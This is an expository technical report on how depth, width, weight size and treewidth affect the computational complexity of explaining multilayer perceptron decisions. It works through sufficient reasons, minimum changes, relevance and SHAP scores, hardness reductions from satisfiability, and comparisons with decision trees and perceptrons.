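# How Depth, Width and Network Structure Affect the Difficulty of Explaining Multilayer Perceptron Decisions

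## Networks, explanation queries and what a parameter measures

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. A trained MLP can sort inputs into classes, for example loan applications into granted and refused. Anyone with access to the network can read its weights, but a refused applicant cannot tell from a list of weights why the loan was refused. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore replaced the vague "why?" with exact questions about a single decision: which features of the application were enough on their own to determine the outcome, what is the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter it, and how much did each feature contribute.

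Each of these questions has a definite answer for every trained network with yes/no features, and a computer can always find it by running the network on all possible inputs. With n features this takes 2ⁿ runs, which is infeasible well before n reaches 100. Computational complexity theory studies whether much faster methods exist. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if the same question takes less computation to answer. They offer this as a formal stand-in for interpretability and do not claim that it is the right definition. Because it is formal, one can try to prove whether the difficulty of explaining an MLP comes from the number of hidden layers, the number of neurons, the width of the layers or the pattern of connections.

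### The models and a small example

An MLP with k layers has a weight matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ and a bias vector b⁽ⁱ⁾ for each layer i. The input is h⁽⁰⁾ = x, whose features are 0 or 1, and each layer computes h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾). In a ReLU network, f is relu(z) = max(0, z) in every layer except the last, which has a single neuron with a step function that outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. During training, the last neuron usually has a smooth function instead, but the class of an input depends only on the sum that goes into that neuron, so using the step doesn't change the class. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, so a network with k layers has k − 1 of them. In this report, depth always means the number of hidden layers. A network with no hidden layers is a perceptron.

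An example network has three binary features and one hidden layer with two neurons. Let s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃. The hidden neurons compute relu(s − 8) and relu(8 − s), and the output neuron applies the step function to ½ minus their sum. The two hidden values add up to the distance between s and 8, so the output is 1 exactly when s = 8. The eight possible inputs give s the values 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15, and only (1,1,0) gives 8. For (0,0,0), the hidden neurons output 0 and 8, so the step function is applied to ½ − 8 = −7½ and the class is 0.

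A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights and activations restricted to −1 and +1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a chain of blocks. Each block multiplies its input by a matrix of ±1 entries and adds a bias, rescales the result with constants obtained in training (batch normalization), and keeps only the sign. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron with two inputs computes y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, then z from 2z = 0.12y + 0.212, and outputs +1 if z ≥ 0. The exact decimals matter little because y can only be −2.5, −0.5 or 1.5, and only −2.5 makes z negative. The neuron therefore outputs −1 for x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1 and +1 in every other case.

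This holds for binarized neurons in general. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, rewrote the whole block as one linear threshold test per neuron. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, use a counting form of this test, in which the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least R of its inputs equal their weights. R is a whole number that depends on the bias and the normalization constants. In the two-input example, R is 1.

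The usual model for comparison is the decision tree. Each inner node tests one feature and branches on its value, 0 or 1, and each leaf gives a class. Barceló and colleagues use a slightly larger family, free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), in which branches may merge as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

All these models can compute the function of the example network. A tree tests x₁, then x₂, then x₃ and needs four leaves. A single binarized neuron computes it with the conditions x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and R = 3. An explanation of a decision depends only on the function, so it is the same for all of them. How hard it is to find depends on the description, because the algorithm works from the description. Complexity results therefore concern the worst case over a whole class of descriptions, and a single small network can only illustrate them.

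### The queries

The example network puts the input (0,0,0) in class 0. A set of features is a sufficient reason for this decision if every input with the same values on those features is also in class 0. The set {x₁} qualifies because when x₁ = 0 the sum s can be 0, 5, 7 or 12, but never 8. The set {x₃} does not, because (1,1,0) also has x₃ = 0 and is in class 1. Checking a sufficient reason means deciding whether one given set qualifies. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) reserves the term for sets from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, and uses "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as synonyms. Barceló and colleagues do not require minimality, which is more convenient here because minimality has a weaker and a stronger form.

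A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* why one such set is comparatively easy to find. Every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, so it is enough to start with all features and try to remove each one once. A feature that could not be removed earlier cannot be removed later, when fewer others remain. For (0,0,0), x₁ can go because {x₂, x₃} is sufficient, x₂ must stay because {x₃} is not, and x₃ can go, which leaves {x₂} after three checks. Starting with x₂ instead gives {x₁}, and these two sets are the only subset-minimal sufficient reasons.

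A minimum sufficient reason has the fewest features of any sufficient reason. In the example both sets have one feature and both are minimum, but a subset-minimal reason is not always minimum. If the class is 1 exactly when x₁ = 1 or x₂ = x₃ = 1, then for the input (1,1,1) the sets {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both subset-minimal, but only {x₁} is minimum. A procedure that drops features one by one may end at {x₂, x₃}, and nothing in its run shows that a smaller sufficient reason exists.

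The minimum change is the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the class. For (0,0,0) it is 2, since no single flip reaches (1,1,0). Sufficient reasons give the same bound. The class cannot change if every feature of a sufficient reason keeps its value. Here {x₁} and {x₂} are both sufficient reasons, so changing the class requires flipping both x₁ and x₂.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. So x₁ and x₂ are relevant, x₃ is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary. The set {x₁, x₃} is sufficient, but it doesn't make x₃ relevant, because {x₁} is sufficient without it. These results hold for one input only. For (0,0,1), the value x₃ = 1 alone rules out class 1, so x₃ is relevant. Huang and colleagues show that testing necessity takes a single check of whether the set of all other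 features is sufficient. Relevance has no such shortcut in general, and listing all the subset-minimal sufficient reasons may take too long. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) points out that even a decision tree can have exponentially many sufficient reasons of the smallest size for one input.

The SHAP score gives each feature a number. It goes back to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, spell it out for models with 0/1 features. Let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that agree with the given one on the features in S. With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over all sets S without i, of

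|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)).

The same number comes out if one fixes the features one after another in some order, notes how much φ changes at the moment when i becomes fixed, and averages over all n! orders. The average output presupposes a probability distribution on the inputs. With uniform inputs, all eight equally likely, the example gives:

| Features fixed at 0 | Inputs left | Of these, in class 1 | φ |
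|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| only x₃ | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| any set with x₁ or x₂ | 4, 2 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature x₃ comes first in two of the six orders, where it raises φ from 1/8 to 1/4. In the other four, φ is already 0 and stays there, so the score of x₃ is 2/6 · 1/8 = +1/24. Feature x₁ changes φ by −1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, and by −1/4 in the one order where it comes after x₃ and before x₂. In the remaining three orders it does not change φ. Its score is therefore −1/12, and x₂ has the same score by symmetry.

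So x₃ is irrelevant but has a non-zero score. As the table shows, fixing x₃ = 0 doubles the share of class 1 when the other two features are free. The score reflects this change, but relevance does not depend on shares. Some researchers regard the non-zero score as a defect. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change a prediction, so a positive score for it misleads the user. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

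An even smaller case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. Their model has two features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 1 − 6α at (0,0) and 1 + 2α at (0,1), where α is any non-zero number. At the input (1,1), x₁ alone fixes the output. The average output is 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1 + α with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed, so x₁ scores ½α − ½α = 0 and x₂ scores α. The output values are odd, but Létoffé and colleagues also prove that there are arbitrarily many Boolean classifiers with unsatisfactory scores. SHAP may still suit someone who wants average influence. Relevance and SHAP are different quantities, so a result about the difficulty of computing one need not carry over to the other.

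### "There is", "for all" and counting

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size, and P is the class of yes/no problems with such an algorithm. For an MLP, the input size is roughly the total number of digits in its weights and biases. The minimum change becomes a yes/no problem if we fix a number k and ask whether some input differs from the given one in at most k features and has the other class. For (0,0,0) and k = 2 the answer is yes, and (1,1,0) proves it, since one run of the network confirms its class. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, though finding such a proof may take long.

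The pattern is reversed for sufficient reasons. A set of features is sufficient if *every* input that agrees with the given one on those features has the same class. A single counterexample can refute this, as (1,1,0) does for {x₃}, so checking sufficiency is in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs.

The minimum sufficient reason problem contains both patterns: *there is* a set of at most k features such that *for all inputs* that agree with the given one on those features, the class is the same. The set alone is not a proof, because the "for all" part must still be checked. Problems of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP given a solver for NP problems. Relevance also has this form, since a feature is relevant exactly when there is a sufficient reason that contains it and is no longer sufficient without it. Huang and colleagues place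 relevance for neural networks in Σ₂ᵖ. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes only n checks, each a coNP question, and so avoids the search over all sets.

Membership in a complexity class puts only an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and hardness provides the lower bound. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Hardness and completeness for coNP and Σ₂ᵖ are defined the same way. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

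Computing SHAP scores requires counting. For every order of the features, the changes in φ add up to the final output minus the value of φ with nothing fixed, so the scores do too: −1/12 − 1/12 + 1/24 = 0 − 1/8. From all three scores, one can work out that one input in eight is in class 1. Arenas and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, computing SHAP scores is always at least as hard as this kind of counting, up to polynomial factors. Counting problems belong to the class #P, which is widely believed to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ. Other queries may still be hard for models where counting is easy. For FBDDs, Arenas and colleagues compute SHAP scores in polynomial time, while Huang and colleagues prove that relevance is NP-hard.

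### Parameters

All these classes are defined by how computation grows with the size of the whole input, so two problems in the same class can still differ in ways that matter in practice. Vertex Cover is the problem of finding k nodes of a graph that touch every edge, and Clique is the problem of finding k nodes that are all directly connected to each other. Both are NP-complete. Vertex Cover can be solved by picking an edge that no chosen node touches, trying each of its two ends, and repeating at most k times. The number of steps is about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so for k = 10 the factor is 1,024 on any graph. For Clique, the obvious method checks every set of k nodes, and a graph with 1,000 nodes has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

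Parameterized complexity measures how a problem's difficulty depends on a chosen quantity k, the parameter, separately from the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but the exponent c is the same for every k. A problem is in XP if an algorithm solves it in time n to the power f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, though the exponent may grow with k. Vertex Cover is FPT, and brute-force search puts Clique in XP. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at some constant. One example is colouring a graph with k colours so that neighbours differ, which is already NP-hard for k = 3. A para-NP-hard problem cannot be in XP unless P = NP.

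The W-hierarchy is a series of complexity classes between FPT and XP. Its classes are defined by the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are set to 1. For W[t], the circuits have constant depth, and every path passes through at most t gates with an unlimited number of inputs. Clique is in W[1] because a single large AND gate can check, for each pair of nodes without an edge, that the two are not both chosen. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) give the order as FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP, where each inclusion is commonly believed to be strict. Hardness for W[1] or above is therefore evidence that no FPT algorithm exists. Barceló and colleagues use a variant of the hierarchy with majority gates.

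For an MLP several quantities can serve as the parameter:

| Parameter | What it measures | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | hidden layers | 1 |
| Neurons | hidden neurons in all layers together | 2 |
| Width | neurons in the largest hidden layer | 2 |
| Weight size | binary digits of the largest weight or bias | 4 |
| Treewidth | how far the connection graph is from a tree | 2 |

A bound on the number of neurons also bounds depth and width, but a bound on width allows any number of layers. Width excludes the input features because otherwise a bound on width would also limit the number of features, and one could run the network on every input.

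Weight size is easy to overlook, but even a very narrow layer can carry a great deal of information if its weights have many digits. For example, a neuron with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a different sum for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Barceló and colleagues found that even for a perceptron, counting the inputs in class 1 is #P-complete when the weights are in ordinary notation, but takes polynomial time when they are small enough to write as tally marks. In a binarized network every weight has absolute value 1, and the threshold R can be a separate parameter.

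Treewidth is defined by covering the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranging the groups in a tree. Every connection must lie inside some group, and the groups that share a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. In the example, each group consists of the two hidden neurons and one other node, so the largest group has three nodes and the treewidth is 2. By the same construction, the treewidth of a network with one hidden layer is at most the number of its hidden neurons.

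The parameter can also belong to the question instead of the network. For example, it can be the number k of features that one may flip, and depth may then be a constant that defines the class of networks. "Hard for networks of depth 3" therefore means something different from "hard with depth as the parameter". Para-NP-hardness with respect to depth means that the problem is NP-hard at some constant depth, so limiting depth alone cannot make it easy. This does not determine whether adding layers makes the problem harder.

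## One hidden layer is enough: hardness proofs and the comparison with decision trees

A hardness proof for MLPs takes a problem known to be hard and translates it into a question about a network. The most convenient problem to start from is satisfiability. A literal is a variable such as x₁ or its negation ¬x₁, a clause joins literals with OR (∨), and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with AND (∧). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of 0s and 1s for its variables makes it true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete.

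### Turning clauses into neurons

Barceló and colleagues prove that an MLP can compute any logical circuit by replacing each gate with neurons. A NOT gate becomes relu(1 − x), and an AND gate with n inputs becomes relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if all n inputs are 1. An OR gate is built by negating the AND of the negated inputs. Where a connection would otherwise skip a layer, they add neurons that copy the value. Translating a CNF formula this way produces up to five hidden layers.

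A single hidden layer is enough if each neuron handles a whole clause. Every clause gets the neuron

relu(1 − sum of the clause's literals),

where ¬x counts as 1 − x. If at least one literal is true, the sum is 1 or more and the neuron outputs 0. If all of them are false, it outputs 1. So the neuron is 1 exactly when its clause is false. The output neuron applies the step function to ½ minus the sum of the hidden values, and the class is 1 exactly when no clause is false.

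For the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), the neurons are relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The network outputs 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1.

The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision only if the network puts every possible input in the same class. If we know one input in class 0, then the empty set is sufficient for it exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. To guarantee such an input, we add a new variable y and a clause containing only y, with the neuron relu(1 − y). Every input with y = 0 is then in class 0, and the longer formula is satisfiable exactly when the original one is.

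In the example, the input x₁ = x₂ = y = 0 gives the hidden values 1, 0 and 1, so the step function receives −1½ and outputs class 0. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, y = 1 gives three zeros and class 1. The empty set is therefore not sufficient, and the counterexample contains a satisfying assignment for the formula. The formula x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ also has two clauses, with the neurons relu(1 − x₁) and relu(x₁). One of these neurons always outputs 1, so every input is in class 0 and the empty set is sufficient.

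A polynomial-time method for checking sufficient reasons in networks with one hidden layer would thus decide satisfiability in polynomial time. Checking is coNP-hard at this depth and at every greater depth, because further layers can copy the hidden values. It is also in coNP for any number of layers, so it is coNP-complete for networks with one or more hidden layers.

This proof does not need large weights. Satisfiability stays NP-complete when every clause has three literals, and in that case all hidden weights are −1, 0 or +1 and all hidden biases lie between −2 and 1. However, the number of neurons grows with the number of clauses, so the proof does not establish whether networks with few neurons are also hard to explain.

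### Four queries on three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues compare MLPs with perceptrons and FBDDs, a class of decision diagrams that includes all decision trees. Besides the sufficient-reason and minimum-change queries, they study counting completions, which means counting the class 1 inputs that agree with the given input on a chosen set of features.

| Query | Trees and FBDDs | Perceptrons | MLPs |
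|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proof for the minimum change uses Vertex Cover. Each node of the graph becomes a feature, and each edge between nodes u and v becomes the clause x_u ∨ x_v. If all features are 0, every clause is false and the class is 0. Flipping a feature to 1 means choosing its node, and the class changes exactly when the chosen nodes touch every edge. For a triangle, the minimum change is 2, because any two nodes touch all three edges and one node touches only two. With clause neurons, this proof also needs only one hidden layer.

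Counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and MLPs, but for perceptrons the hardness depends on large weights. The proof starts from the problem of counting how many subsets of given numbers add up to at most k, and turns those numbers into weights. Even with large weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any desired percentage. For MLPs, the clause construction shows that counting remains hard even with small weights. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the MLP count this way, because an estimate within 10% of the true count, for example, is 0 exactly when the count is 0 and would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

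The polynomial entries for perceptrons follow from the fact that each feature's contribution to the sum does not depend on the other features. Take the weights 3, −5 and −2, the bias 0 and the input (1,0,1). The sum is 1 and the class is 1. If all features are free, the sum can fall to −7. Fixing x₂ = 0 raises this minimum by 5, and fixing x₁ = 1 raises it by 3. Fixing x₃ = 1 does not raise it, because the sum is already lowest when x₃ is 1. The algorithm sorts the features by how much they raise the minimum, largest first, and fixes them in that order until the minimum is no longer negative. With x₂ fixed the minimum is −2, and with x₁ and x₂ fixed it is 1, so {x₁, x₂} is the minimum sufficient reason. Sorting also gives the minimum change, since flipping x₂ alone lowers the sum from 1 to −4. In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of a feature depends on which neurons are active, which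 depends on the other features, so there is no single order to sort by.

For trees and FBDDs, an algorithm can check a sufficient reason by deleting every branch that contradicts a fixed value and testing whether all leaves that remain reachable have the same class. Another algorithm finds the minimum change by working upwards from the leaves. A leaf gets the value 0 if its class differs from the input's and infinity if it doesn't. An inner node gets either the value of the child that the input leads to or 1 plus the value of the other child, whichever is smaller. In the four-leaf tree that tests x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn and outputs 1 only for (1,1,0), the input (0,0,0) gives the x₃ node the value 0, the x₂ node the value 1 and the root the value 2, which is the minimum change found earlier.

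Both algorithms take time proportional to the size of the tree or diagram, and counting works in a similar way from the leaves up. They depend on the rule that no path tests a feature twice, so a choice further down never conflicts with one higher up. An MLP cannot be split into separate parts like this, because every input passes through all neurons and one feature may feed every neuron in the first hidden layer.

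Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, because there are so many sets of features to choose from. Barceló and colleagues prove this by reduction from finding a smallest dominating set in a directed acyclic graph, which is NP-hard. A set of nodes is dominating if every node outside it has an incoming edge from a node inside it. Their tree has one feature per node and tests each node's feature before those of the nodes with edges into it. At the first feature with value 0, the tree checks whether any node with an edge into that one has value 1, and outputs 1 if so and 0 otherwise. If all features are 1, it outputs 1. For the all-ones input, a set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the corresponding nodes form a dominating set.

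### The minimum sufficient reason in an MLP

In an MLP, there are many candidate sets and each one is hard to check. To show that these two difficulties together make the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard, Barceló and colleagues start from Shortest Implicant Core, which Christopher Umans proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It concerns formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of terms, where each term is an AND of literals. The question is whether some set of at most k literals from the last term makes the whole formula true, whatever values the other variables take.

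This resembles the minimum sufficient reason problem for an input that makes the last term true, except that a sufficient reason may also use features outside that term. For example, take x₃ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂) with k = 1 and the input (1,1,1). The set {x₃} is sufficient, but neither x₁ nor x₂ is sufficient on its own, so the answer is yes for the minimum sufficient reason problem and no for Shortest Implicant Core.

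The remedy is to write down k + 1 copies of the formula, join them with AND, and give each copy its own version of every variable outside the last term. In the example this gives

(x₃ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂)) ∧ (x₃′ ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂)).

Fixing x₃ = 1 no longer helps, because x₃′ is free. In general, k features cannot include outside variables from all k + 1 copies, so in at least one copy, a sufficient reason of size k must rely on the last term alone. Its features from that term then solve the original problem.

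Barceló and colleagues state only that their lower bounds hold for a "small, fixed number of layers". With clause neurons, the construction here has two hidden layers. In the first layer, a neuron relu(sum of literals − (r − 1)) outputs 1 exactly when a term with r literals is true. In the second, a neuron relu(1 − sum of terms) for each copy of the formula outputs 1 exactly when that copy is false. The output neuron is unchanged.

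The upper bounds in the table hold for any number of layers, because running the network once always takes polynomial time. The problems therefore fall in the same complexity classes whether the network has two hidden layers or a hundred, so Barceló and colleagues use parameterized classes to look for a difference.

### Relevance and probabilistic reasons

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. Huang and colleagues note that relevance can be decided in polynomial time for decision trees. One method uses the leaves of the other class. Each such leaf gives the set of features on its path whose values differ from the input's, and a feature is relevant if it appears in a set that contains none of the other sets. The four-leaf tree has only one leaf of class 1, and its path differs from (0,0,0) in x₁ and x₂, so x₁ and x₂ are relevant and x₃ is not.

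In an FBDD, merged branches can produce exponentially many paths, and deciding relevance becomes NP-hard. Huang and colleagues prove this by giving every occurrence of a literal in a CNF formula its own feature and adding one target feature. If the target is 1, the diagram tests whether every clause has a true literal. If the target is 0, it tests whether two true literals contradict each other, such as x₁ in one clause and ¬x₁ in another. In the input to be explained, the target is 1 and every literal is true. A sufficient reason that contains a contradictory pair works for both values of the target, so the target is unnecessary. The target is relevant only if some sufficient reason avoids all such pairs, and such a reason gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

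Relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for DNF formulas. A network with one hidden layer can compute any DNF formula by using one hidden neuron per term and an output neuron that applies the step function to the sum of their outputs minus ½. Relevance is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard for these networks too. Since it is in Σ₂ᵖ for all neural networks, adding layers cannot move it into a higher complexity class.

Some of the difficulty exists even without a hidden layer. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that deciding whether a feature of a perceptron is irrelevant is coNP-complete, so deciding whether it is relevant is NP-complete. They also show how many sufficient reasons a perceptron can have. Suppose it outputs 1 if at least half of the features are 1, and all features of the input are 1. Every set of half the features is then a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and with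 20 features there are 184,756 such sets. Every feature is obviously relevant in this symmetric case, but with unequal weights there may be just as many reasons and no such easy way to tell which features are relevant.

Checking whether a feature is necessary is easy at any depth, because with yes/no features it only requires flipping the feature and running the network once more. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) also reports that necessary features can be detected efficiently in neural networks.

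A user may also accept a reason that holds for most inputs instead of all. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features δ-relevant if the class stays the same with probability at least δ when those features are fixed at their current values and the others are random. They prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits whenever ½ ≤ δ < 1. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether a majority of candidates pass an easy test, and NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP given a solver for PP. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from checking whether the class stays the same with high enough probability. The hardness carries over to MLPs because they can compute any Boolean circuit. The theorem does not limit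 the circuit's depth, so it does not show how many hidden layers are enough to make the problem this hard.

Sampling removes only part of this difficulty. Wäldchen and colleagues relax the problem so that an algorithm need only distinguish between sets whose probabilities differ by at least some margin γ. Sampling random inputs is then enough to solve the PP part. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features already comes within a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can hardly guarantee a better result than that.

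*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the same question is in NP for decision trees. Removing features one at a time is less reliable for relevant sets than for ordinary sufficient reasons, because adding a feature can lower the probability. In the example with (0,0,0), seven of the eight inputs are in class 0, but only three of the four with x₃ = 0 are, so the empty set is 0.8-relevant and {x₃} is not. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) therefore also considers locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be dropped, and proves that they can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and several related models.

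### Reasons that hold for every input

Bassan and colleagues compare explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if, for every input, the values of these features determine the class, whatever values the other features take.

Checking this is coNP-complete even for perceptrons. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target T. The numbers become the weights of a perceptron, one more feature gets the weight ½, and the bias is −(T + ¼). For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8, the sum is

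3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ + ½x₄ − 8¼.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, this is −¼ if x₄ = 0 and +¼ if x₄ = 1. Here x₄ changes the class, so {x₁, x₂, x₃} is not a global sufficient reason. With the target 9, no selection of the numbers brings the sum close enough to the threshold for x₄ to change the class. For a single input, we can compute the sum of the fixed features, but the global question covers all 2ⁿ of these sums. The hardness depends on large weights, because small weights produce few different sums, and we can list them all.

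Finding a minimum global sufficient reason is in one respect easier than finding a minimum reason for a single decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of all features that can change the class for at least one input. Because this removes the search among exponentially many sets, the global problem is coNP-complete for MLPs, while the single-decision problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

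| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, one input | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessity, one input | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Checking a global sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum global sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Necessity for every input | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

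The first row applies to FBDDs in general, but relevance can be decided in polynomial time for decision trees. Bassan and colleagues conclude that, for a single input, hidden layers make it harder to check a reason, find a minimum one and identify irrelevant features. They conclude that the global versions of these queries do not get harder. Another global query does, since deciding whether a feature is necessary for every input takes polynomial time for perceptrons but is coNP-complete for MLPs.

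### How much the comparison with trees proves

The complexity results measure time relative to the size of the model, and a tree can be much larger than a network that computes the same function, so these results alone don't justify replacing networks with trees. For example, the earlier perceptron that outputs 1 if at least 10 of its 20 features are 1 is both smaller and easier to explain than an equivalent tree. In such a tree, the path of an input with exactly ten 1s has to test all ten of them, because flipping an untested 1 would change the correct class but not the path. Two different inputs of this kind therefore never share a leaf, so the tree needs at least 184,756 leaves, one for each such input.

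An FBDD computes the same function with at most 210 inner nodes, since it can merge all branches with the same number of 1s so far. But unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can translate every network with one hidden layer into an FBDD, because it would also let one check sufficient reasons in polynomial time. The results support only the narrower claim that someone who already has a tree of reasonable size can answer most of these queries quickly, with no such guarantee for an MLP of the same size.

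Trees also need explaining, because the path an input takes can include features that aren't needed to fix its class. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* distinguishes this path, the direct reason, from a sufficient reason without superfluous features. In the four-leaf tree, the path for (1,0,0) tests x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, although x₂ = 0 alone fixes the class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that even trees optimized for interpretability should come with computed explanations. This is only a mild objection to the comparison, because removing superfluous features from a path takes one fast check per feature.

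A more serious limitation is that the hardness results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas and were not trained on data. Assuming P ≠ NP, the proofs rule out an algorithm that is fast on all networks, but a trained network may still have regularities that make its decisions easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest searching for parameters that describe more precisely how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice.

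Computing time is also an imperfect measure of what people can understand. An algorithm can find the minimum sufficient reason of a perceptron with a thousand features almost instantly, but the reason may contain several hundred features, too many for most people to learn much from. Barceló and colleagues reply that most definitions of interpretability refer to people in a subjective way, and say they are studying how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom. They also concede that the ranking of models depends on the query. Perceptrons do better than trees on minimum sufficient reasons but worse on counting.

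## More hidden layers and the cost of finding a minimum change

The hardness results for MLPs already hold at a small, fixed depth, so ordinary complexity classes cannot distinguish shallow from deep networks. To look for a difference in how hard it is to find a minimum change, Barceló and colleagues treated k, the number of features one may flip, as a parameter.

A small k is realistic, since a refused loan applicant has little use for a list of forty changes. With 100 features, 5,050 inputs differ from the given one in one or two features, and about 79 million differ in one to five. Trying every change to at most k of n features takes roughly nᵏ runs of the network, so the problem is in XP for every fixed number of hidden layers. Depth can only affect how much faster than this search an algorithm can be.

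### One hidden layer and the W-hierarchy

An FPT algorithm is unlikely even with one hidden layer. The Dominating Set problem is to find k nodes of a graph such that every other node has a neighbour among them. Fellows, Flum and colleagues (2008) cite this problem as W[2]-complete in *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates*. To express it as a network, we give each node a feature and a clause neuron relu(1 − sum), where the sum runs over the features of the node and its neighbours. The neuron outputs 1 if neither the node nor any of its neighbours is chosen, and 0 otherwise. With the same output neuron as in the clause construction, k flips from the all-zeros input can change the class exactly when the graph has a dominating set of size k, so finding the minimum change is W[2]-hard.

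More hidden layers raise this lower bound. A neuron that computes relu(1 − sum) on inputs of 0 or 1 is a NOR gate, because it outputs 1 if all inputs are 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. For even t, Fellows and colleagues describe a W[t]-complete problem whose formulas consist of t levels of nested NORs. Each level takes one layer of the network, and the output neuron computes the last. Finding a minimum change is therefore W[4]-hard with three hidden layers and W[6]-hard with five.

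Proving that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones requires both a lower bound that rises with depth and an upper bound that places shallow networks in a fixed level of the hierarchy. Without the upper bound, shallow networks might be just as hard. The W-hierarchy makes such an upper bound awkward to prove because its circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, whereas a neuron can count how many of its inputs are active.

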